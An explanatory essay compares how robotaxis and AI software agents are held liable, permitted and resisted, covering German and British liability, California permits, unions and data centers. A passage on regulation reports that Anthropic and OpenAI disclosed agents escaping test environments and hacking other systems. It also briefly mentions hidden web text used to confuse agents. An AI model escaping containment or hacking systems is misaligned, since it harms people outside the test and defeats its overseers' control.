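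Germany instead holds the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, liable for injuries even without fault and requires the keeper to carry insurance, as for an ordinary car. A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is on call, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. If the car was driving itself, the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit. To recover more, a victim has to prove fault or a defect. The British scheme limits payments only for property damage.

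For a robotaxi, the two systems lead to much the same result, because the operator usually owns the cars and buys the insurance. They differ more for a privately owned car. In Germany the first claim is made against the owner and the owner's insurer, and there is no equivalent of Britain's authorized company, which is responsible for how the car drives.

American courts still mostly decide these cases one at a time under ordinary product-liability law, as Greenberg Traurig's *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations* notes. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues for the simpler rule in its title.

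### Did liability slow the cars down?

Liability probably delayed some cars that companies wanted to sell to the public. Audi developed a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its A8 sedan but in 2020 gave up on releasing it, when approval rules and liability were both unsettled. Carmakers could sell much of the same technology at Level 2 and leave most of the responsibility with the driver.

There is little sign that liability held back robotaxis. Cruise's reported settlement was about a thousandth of what General Motors spent on the company. If each of the three serious crashes in Waymo's safety data cost $10 million, and each of its other 180 injury crashes cost $100,000, the total would be $48 million over 271.3 million miles, or about 18 cents a mile. This assumes Waymo would pay for all of them, including crashes that other drivers caused.

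A single verdict as large as the one in Miami would add another 90 cents to Waymo's cost for each of those miles. Alphabet could pay it easily, but a start-up might not survive. California requires companies to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds before they test or deploy automated cars. Any serious developer could afford that, but it wouldn't come close to covering such a verdict.

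Liability also favors companies that own their fleets. An operator maintains its cars, controls where they go and earns money from every trip, which can help cover future claims. A carmaker that sells a self-driving car gets most of its money at the sale but may be liable for the car's driving for years afterward, while someone else maintains it. Tesla will face this problem if it allows unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027 as planned.

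Liability seems to have influenced who deployed driverless cars more than when they arrived. The surviving US robotaxi companies are either very large or owned by very large companies, although size also helped them pay for a decade of engineering.

### When a software agent makes the mistake

Suppose an online shop's agent repairs the checkout page but charges 2,000 customers twice. The customers will ask the shop for their money back. The shop may try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, and their contract will largely determine how much the shop gets.

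A small Canadian case illustrates the first step. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada refused him the discount and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

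The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. A company that uses an agent to serve its customers can't disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistakes. Moffatt also didn't need an expert to inspect the chatbot's software, because a screenshot showed the wrong answer.

The second step is less favorable to the shop, because AI companies usually limit what they will pay. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. Large businesses can negotiate better terms, but even they may recover little. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million. Delta's lawsuit alleged gross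 negligence, partly because such caps often don't apply to it. The update was ordinary software, but an AI agent's supplier could rely on the same kind of clause.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't use contract terms to escape this liability. These rules address the cost of proving a software defect, for AI agents as well as cars.

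But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to individuals' private property or personal data. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs may have a claim. A shop cannot claim under the directive for lost sales, and neither can a customer who has lost only money. Contracts will still determine who pays for most of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make.

### Insurers and the shared mistake

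The shop could buy insurance, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

Insurers can manage large losses if they happen at different times. If 10,000 businesses use the same AI agent and each has a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year, an insurer covering them all can expect claims of about $5 million. If one faulty update hits all of them on the same day, the claims come to $500 million. A self-driving fleet can also suffer many losses at once, but its cars are in a few cities and its operator can take them off the road. Thousands of unrelated companies might be running the same agent.

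Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety audit. Such policies could eventually favor suppliers that can pass an audit, much as liability favored large robotaxi fleets. For now, a business can generally start using an AI agent without insurance, which it could not do with a car.

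### When strangers are harmed

Liability might hold back agents less than self-driving cars because most of agents' mistakes cost money, and the people affected can settle the matter by contract. This reasoning is sound for the double-charged customers but works less well for people who never signed a contract.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was repeatedly rejected. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The next year she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. A contract between Workday and an employer can't settle those applicants' claims. Workday told the court that employers had used its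 software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

Other strangers have had less success in court. ChatGPT generated a false accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Airline passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike failure also sued, but a judge ruled that federal airline law barred their claims.

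Many such claims would face a more general obstacle. US courts usually don't let people sue for negligence or a defective product when they have lost only money, unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. A pedestrian with a broken leg can sue a robotaxi company she has never dealt with, but a supplier that goes bankrupt because another firm's agent canceled the wrong orders may have no claim against the company that built the agent.

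Liability therefore probably restrains agents less than it restrains cars, though partly because strangers bear losses that nobody has agreed to cover. That difference would shrink if agents caused physical harm, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers. The injured patients would not be bound by the software contract, and they could bring the same kinds of claims people now bring against robotaxi companies.

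## Who has to give permission?

The operator of a driverless car may need several permits before the car can carry paying passengers, and the requirements depend mostly on the state.

### Two agencies in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can charge for rides in them.

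In California, a company first needs a DMV permit to test its cars with a safety driver, then a second to test them with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer them to the public. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for a heavy truck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

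The CPUC mainly reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which explains, for example, how a blind passenger will find the right car and what staff will do if a stranger threatens the people inside. The commission let Waymo advance in stages. From February 2022, Waymo could charge for rides with a safety driver on board (CPUC, 2022). That November it got permission to carry passengers for free with nobody at the wheel, and in August 2023 to charge for those rides too.

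Few companies have reached that stage. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only six that have ever received a permit for driverless testing. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists only one active permit for paid driverless rides, held by Waymo. Zoox has pilot permits, which don't allow fares, and Tesla is not on the list.

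### Waymo's August 2026 approval

Waymo's latest expansion in California, which included San Diego and Sacramento, took more than nine months from the DMV's approval to the first public rides.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | DMV approves the larger area and the Ojai van | – |
| January 28, 2026 | Waymo sends the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan | 68 |
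| May 1, 2026 | CPUC staff ask for more information | 93 |
| May 15, 2026 | Waymo replies | 14 |
| August 14, 2026 | CPUC staff approve the plan | 91 |
| September 1, 2026 | Waymo opens in San Diego | 18 |

The commission accounted for 184 of these 284 days and Waymo for the other 100. For its two previous expansions, Waymo filed its plan eight or nine days after the DMV's approval. This time it took 68 days, so it probably had other preparations to finish. The table leaves out the DMV's review and the testing before it.

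The approval covers 18 counties, but Waymo said it would expand gradually, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

Cities had no vote on whether driverless taxis came to their streets. San Diego's transit agency argued that local governments should have a say, but staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that this was a policy question they could not reopen while reviewing one company's plan. They also said that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and the DMV had approved the area before the transit agency protested.

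### How to ticket a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

Since July 1, 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a self-driving car company, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

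The notice has no set penalty. According to the California State Assembly paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy either, so the department may depend on companies to report their own violations. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company anyway. He thinks that keeping score might be enough to motivate a company, and that the important thing is what happens afterward.

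A human driver who commits too many traffic violations loses their license. The same limit would not make sense for Waymo, whose cars together drive about as far every half hour as an average American driver does in a year. The DMV would instead have to count violations per mile and decide what rate is too high.

The department can now impose milder penalties if the rate is too high. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The 2026 rules let the department order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, and in November it barred Waymo from freeways but let the rest of the company's service continue.

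Operators must also report each car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV had previously learned of such cases from social media and the news.

### Texas, Arizona and the federal government

Arizona requires much less. Under a March 2018 order from its governor, a company only had to state in writing that its cars met certain conditions, such as obeying traffic laws and stopping safely if the system failed. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars and barred cities from making their own rules. Texas has since begun requiring commercial services to get state authorization, but companies still largely vouch for their own cars.

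These states can still stop a company. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for parts such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and the federal government doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. When NHTSA ruled on a Zoox application in July 2026, it acknowledged that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A company whose cars have ordinary controls can therefore release new driving software without asking NHTSA.

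NHTSA mostly acts after cars are on the road. It can seek a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. They reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026. California now requires the same reports, and will keep requiring them if the federal government stops.

A car without a steering wheel is harder to certify because some standards were written for cars with human drivers. Zoox needed an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for mirrors and windshield wipers. NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it had received the application and granted it on July 31, 2026, just over ten months later (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption lasts two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox had 105 vehicles, so the cap will not limit it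 soon. Zoox still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge for rides.

The cap would matter much more to Tesla, whose Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. At 2,500 a year, Tesla would need 400 years to build the million robotaxis in Elon Musk's pay package. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it, rather than applying for an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit of that claim, which the agency opened on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put the car into commercial service in Austin. The audit is examining, among other things, whether Tesla based its certification on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

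NHTSA is paying for a three-year project to develop the first performance standards for driverless cars, so the standards may not be ready before 2029.

For now, the states still decide whether to allow driverless cars, but Congress has tried to replace their differing rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale of a driverless car if its manufacturer has prepared a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Democrat Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, had withdrawn her support and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports. Another House committee approved a framework for driverless trucks in May, but in June Holland & Knight (2026) could not tell whether either chamber would agree on a broader bill.

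### Britain, Europe and China

Under Britain's scheme, due in 2027, a taxi-like service will also need the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis. In August 2022, the European Union adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles, with an initial limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In China, cities do much of the permitting. Shenzhen's rules, in effect since August 2022, allow cars with no driver only in areas the city has designated.

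### Did the rules cause the delay?

If permits had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have appeared soon after a state allowed them. They did not.

| State | Cars with no driver allowed | First driverless taxi service | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 (Cruise, Austin) | 5 years 3 months |
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo, Phoenix area) | 2 years 7 months |
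| California | April 2018 | June 2022 (Cruise, San Francisco) | 4 years 2 months |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026 (Waymo, Miami) | 6 years 6 months |

California has the strictest rules of the four, but it got a service before Texas and Florida did. Cruise still waited 209 days for permission to charge for driverless rides, and Waymo waited 241, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. These waits were only part of a much longer delay. The commission created the permit in November 2020, but Waymo did not apply until December 2022.

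Rules can also discourage a company from preparing a service at all, and waiting times don't measure that. But any company that disliked California's rules could have gone to Arizona. Waymo went there and still took more than two and a half years to open a driverless service.

Rules have had a much larger effect on where the cars operate. In November 2025 Waymo hoped to expand to Dallas, Miami and Washington, DC, according to CBS News. It has since opened in Dallas and Miami, but Washington still doesn't allow the service. A bill revised in November 2026 would let each operator run up to 200 vehicles there (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). New York's traffic law has also kept driverless taxis out of New York City. The law is now the main obstacle in these places, because the same cars already carry passengers elsewhere.

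Federal standards also held back one type of vehicle. In February 2022, General Motors asked for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise taxi with no steering wheel, and it was still waiting for a decision when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024. Cruise didn't need the exemption to offer rides in ordinary cars.

### Releasing a software agent

Most software agents need no license. In the United States, a company can usually release one to customers nationwide on the same day without asking a regulator. The customer usually gives the permission that matters. For example, an online shop's owner decides whether an agent can read the checkout code, change it or put the changes live.

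Governments have mostly taken powers to intervene after an AI model is released. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind that agents run on, and restrict their sale. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). Providers have to follow the law's requirements, but they don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

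The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests.

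If those lawyers are right, Europe does not restrict AI companies at a stage where California already restricts car companies. California requires a permit even for a test with a safety driver, because other people use the same roads. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment can also harm people who never agreed to be part of the test.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using an older power over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could force changes to how it designs its models (Axios,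 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

Such controls don't delay an agent's release, but using them after release could be more disruptive than restricting self-driving cars. California's freeway order affected one company's cars on one type of road. If the European Commission restricted a widely used model, businesses in 27 countries could lose their agents at once.

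### A staged permit for prescriptions

Agents face stricter rules when they do work that already requires a license. Software that diagnoses disease, for instance, may need clearance as a medical device. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

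| Patients | What a doctor checks | Nearest equivalent for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Testing with a safety driver |
| Up to the 500th | Decisions, after the AI has made them | Driverless testing |
| After the 500th | A weekly sample | Public service with reports to the regulator |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit works like a robotaxi's operational design domain, because it prevents the AI from choosing drugs with more dangerous side effects.

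The first stages are too short to prove that the AI is safe. If the doctor finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driving gives 95% confidence only that the AI makes such mistakes with fewer than about 3% of patients. If there were no serious mistakes among 500 patients, the figure would fall to 0.6%. Like California's test miles, these stages can catch a bad system but can't reliably detect rare failures. Utah can accept this limitation more easily because a badly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a car crash.

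Nolla's permission applies only in Utah. States set their own rules on who can prescribe, so the company will probably need separate approval to expand, much as Waymo does.

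## Why did unions, cities and residents resist?

San Diego residents did not get to vote on driverless taxis. The state approved Waymo's service there in August 2026. That was the last approval the company needed, Aere reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026). Two weeks after the cars began taking passengers, the city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

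### What the opponents object to

Drivers fear losing their work. "I'm not against technology, but we need fair," Hussein, who campaigned against Waymo with other San Diego taxi drivers, told KPBS (2025). So far the loss is small nationally. Waymo's cars drove 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, about as far as 4,900 full-time taxi drivers would at an average of 20 mph, and some of those trips would not have happened without Waymo. But if the company reaches its target of 20,000 cars and keeps them as busy, they will do the work of about 25,000 drivers, mostly in a few dozen cities.

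The Teamsters, a union with more than a million members, many of them truck and delivery drivers, want every vehicle to have a human operator and each community to be able to set its own rules. Companies developing driverless trucks reply that the trucks will create local driving jobs and that widespread driverless trucking is decades away, according to FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California’s anti-autonomous truck bill*. But the companies promise investors faster deployment, so the long timeline can reassure truck drivers only if the companies fall short of that promise.

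City officials complain mostly about blocked streets. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to charge for driverless rides throughout the city. According to the California State Assembly paper, it cited 911 calls about cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes to hours, often on bus routes. By that August, the fire department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way. An empty car has no driver for firefighters to order out of the way. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, adds that California doesn't require companies to send anyone to the scene, so local crews may have to deal with the car themselves.

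The companies answer that their cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. That is a good reason to allow the cars, but it doesn't solve the problem of cars blocking fire crews.

Residents also object that companies are running a commercial experiment on public streets without asking them, and that the cars film everyone they pass. Each of Waymo's Jaguars has 29 cameras. Police in San Francisco and Los Angeles have used footage from driverless cars in investigations. Waymo says it reviews each police request for footage and resists those that are too broad, but pedestrians have no practical way to avoid being filmed.

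Some disabled people have the most to gain from the cars. The head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas, quoted by Waymo (2026), called them a step toward "safe, independent travel" for people whose medical conditions limit their driving. His foundation is a Waymo partner, but the cars do help anyone who can't drive and would otherwise depend on relatives or a bus. The benefit is smaller for people who can't leave a wheelchair, because Waymo generally sends them a different vehicle with a human driver.

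### Whether a city can refuse

Most of these disputes are about preemption, the power of a state to override local rules. California and Texas decide at the state level whether to allow driverless cars, so cities there can protest but can't refuse them. According to Axios, about half the country permits driverless cars, while New York and Washington, DC, still require a human operator. Elsewhere, state law doesn't address the question, so cities can try their own rules. Portland, Oregon, has had its own permit rules since 2018. Pickar (2026) reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that in July 2026 the city's council was debating a cap on fleet size and whether it wanted the cars at all.

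Preemption also makes the unions' task harder in states that already allow the cars, where they have to pass a new law and get the governor to sign it. Elsewhere, they only have to block any bill that would allow the cars.

| Contest | What opponents wanted | Who decided | Effect on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | No round-the-clock paid service | State commission | Service went ahead, but the state later changed its terms |
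| California trucks, 2023 and 2024 | A human in every heavy truck | Governor, by veto | Possibly some delay |
| New York, 2026 | No driverless taxis outside New York City | Governor | Stopped |
| Boston and Massachusetts, 2025 and 2026 | A human in every car | Governor dropped a bill to legalize the cars | Stopped so far |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | A human in every car | Mayor, by veto | No new rule, and no service yet |
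| San Diego, 2026 | Local control | State commission | Little or none |

### California

In July 2023, San Francisco activists began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, which immobilized the cars until someone removed the cones. The activists wanted to influence an upcoming vote by the California Public Utilities Commission, but on August 10 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours. San Francisco sued the commission that December, and Waymo kept operating.

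The fire department's complaints had more effect than the cones. In 2024 the legislature responded to the city's safety officials with a law on how companies must deal with emergency crews. Since July 2026, a company has had to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, far faster than Waymo managed during the December 2025 power cut. Emergency officials can also have a car moved. But by late July, after robotaxis had caused trouble in July 4 traffic, San Francisco was taking its complaints to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

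The Teamsters' main bill would have required a trained human in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that legislators passed it 105 to six in 2023. The Teamsters estimated that California had about 200,000 commercial truck drivers (Associated Press, 2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then vetoed a nearly identical one in 2024. In his second veto message, reproduced in CARB's *2024*, he pointed out that California was already the only state actively prohibiting such trucks and that the DMV was drafting rules to admit them in stages.

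The union also pushed for other measures. A bill described by Teamsters (2024) would have required companies to get local approval before operating, but it never became law. A narrower bill would have required a human on board for driverless deliveries, with fines of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 after that. It stalled in the state senate in September 2025, according to STA (2026).

The DMV allowed heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, without requiring a human on board. The union's campaign may have made the department more cautious, but the DMV's own rules had barred those trucks since 2018, so it is hard to say how much of the wait the union caused.

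Times of San Diego (2026) reports that San Diego's transit agency board voted 12 to 1 in January 2026 to seek local control, protest to the state, and try to keep the cars from serving the airport. CPUC (2026) lists 29 favorable responses to Waymo's plan. The commission approved the plan over the agency's protest.

### New York, Massachusetts and Minneapolis

New York's unions got the outcome they wanted on driverless taxis without a vote. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run the taxis outside New York City, according to Bloomberg News' *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). She withdrew the plan on February 19 because "the support was not there", her spokesperson said in Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000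 drivers, praised her decision. The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) reports that Waymo responded that thousands of New Yorkers had tried its cars elsewhere and wanted them at home.

In New York City, Waymo had been testing eight cars with specialists at the wheel. Its permission to do so expired on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to renew it, according to Zipper (2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*). Popa (2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*) attributes Waymo's defeat there mostly to the taxi lobby.

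Boston's councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would bar driverless taxis until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs. After that, each car would still need a human operator able to intervene, Insurance Journal reports. Four labor organizations would have seats on a committee advising the mayor, according to Reason (2025). Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who ran the city's streets department, told GBH (2025) that Waymo had not shown it could handle a place like Boston. A Waymo spokesman said the city would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", quoted in The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*.

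In the spring of 2026, after meeting labor leaders, including some from a union that represents over 70,000 app drivers, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless taxis across Massachusetts. The Boston Globe revealed this in November, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The unions are still campaigning. They rallied in Cambridge in October, according to *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

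Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, so Minneapolis could attempt a rule of its own. Its council voted to require a licensed "safety monitor" in each car, with immediate access to the controls and pay of at least the minimum wage. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Waymo calling this a "de facto ban". That description is fair, because a monitor earning $16 an hour in a car that gives 16 rides in a 16-hour day would add $16 to the cost of every ride, and Waymo would still have to pay for the self-driving equipment. The mayor vetoed the rule, and on October 15 the council failed to override him, with seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

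*Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reported that labor groups had blocked bills favorable to the industry in at least eight states by May 2026. Opposition has become a serious limit on where the cars can expand, but it explains little of the original delay. People in Chandler, Arizona, were throwing rocks at Waymo's test vans by 2018, but the tests continued, and most of the organized campaigns began after driverless taxis were carrying passengers.

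### Burned cars and a Chinese case

On June 8, 2025, people protesting against immigration raids in downtown Los Angeles burned at least five Waymo cars. Waymo temporarily stopped serving the area but said it didn't think its cars had been singled out. They may have been convenient targets, since an empty car can't drive away from a crowd standing around it. Some people online defended the burnings because of the cars' cameras. Waymo lost several cars and some business, but the terms on which it operates didn't change.

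In 2024, Baidu ran one of the world's largest driverless taxi services in Wuhan, in central China. Its cheapest rides cost about 4 yuan (roughly 55 US cents), compared with about 18 yuan for an ordinary taxi. That June, a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the service because its drivers were losing income. The complaint spread widely on social media, but Baidu's cars kept running. Chinese cities have much more control over permits than San Diego does, but this didn't help Wuhan's taxi drivers because the city government had backed Baidu's project.

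### Who can refuse a software agent?

AI agents don't use city streets, so a city has no obvious way to stop them. One answer to Karpathy's question about a traffic cone for agents is that website owners can block them or add hidden text to confuse them. Owners can also sue, as Amazon did in November 2025 when the AI company Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon's site for users. But an agent that repairs an online shop's checkout page may never visit anyone else's website. Only the shop's owner can refuse that agent, and the owner saves money by using it.

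Union contracts sometimes give employees a say in how their employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won an agreement that studios can't use AI to write or rewrite scripts, or require writers to use it. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Few programmers do, though their work is among the first that AI agents have taken on.

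Unions can also ask for laws. In September 2026, they won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed in California, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The new laws limit the use of AI in firing workers, monitoring them and caring for patients. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made it hard for her to work with software that scores her empathy.

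Newsom, who had twice refused to require a human in heavy trucks, vetoed the other two bills, which would have protected health care workers. He is expected to run for president, and union leaders had said the bills would affect whether they supported him. The laws he signed can change what an agent is allowed to do at work, but they don't require an employer to keep hiring people.

### Jobs that never appear

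A taxi driver can see the Waymo that took her passenger, but someone who would have been hired as a junior analyst has no such evidence. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs.

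It names AI only as a possible cause. Companies also hired unusually fast after the pandemic, and higher interest rates may have since made them cautious. Even if AI caused most of the gap, the people affected would struggle to organize. A person who never got a job can't strike, usually has no union, and doesn't know which employer would have hired them. San Diego's taxi drivers, by contrast, knew whom to lobby and what to ask for.

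### Data centers

AI agents need data centers, and residents often have a say over those. A data center may need a zoning change, a power connection and a lot of water, and neighbors worry about noise and their electricity bills. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large proposed data center. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion in US projects blocked or delayed by March 2025. California's new laws for 2026 include some on data centers, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026).

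New Yorkers don't get driverless rides if their city keeps Waymo out, but businesses in Tucson can keep using the same AI agents, running on computers elsewhere, even if their city rejects a data center. Local opposition could still slow agents everywhere if enough places refused data centers, because a shortage of computing power would make agents more expensive or limit how many people could use them. Residents would then be slowing agents as a side effect of protecting their water and electricity, with no control over which jobs the agents do.

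### People who use AI and want it to slow down

In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Those users are worldwide, while the poll covered only US adults, but many Americans must both use AI and want its development to slow.

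A student can, without contradiction, find a chatbot useful and worry that it will take the job she is studying for. The job would be no safer if she alone stopped using it. The same is true of an employee whose company requires him to use AI.

Driverless cars have fewer users to defend them than widely used AI models do. Most Americans have never ridden in one, so a governor who keeps them out takes nothing away from most voters. A governor who tried to ban a widely used AI model would anger people who rely on it every day, including some who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. Politicians can more easily restrict particular uses of AI, such as firing people, or refuse a data center that few local voters want.

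## What does it take to add one more car, or one more software agent?

Once a city allows Waymo to operate, the company still has to put cars there. Its newest model is the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds. All riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have been able to ride in one since August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

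Zeekr ships the van to Los Angeles without Chinese driving or internet software, which US rules restrict. Waymo and the parts maker Magna then install Waymo's computer and sensors at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Nearly 1,000 vans were sitting at the factory in mid-August, according to 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026).

### The price of one more robotaxi

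| Robotaxi | Cost per vehicle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | About $200,000 | Press estimates |
| Waymo's Ojai | $98,000 to $125,000 | Press estimates |
| Tesla's Cybercab | Under $30,000 | Elon Musk's forecast in 2024 |
| Baidu's RT6 | About $28,000 | Baidu's statement in 2024 |

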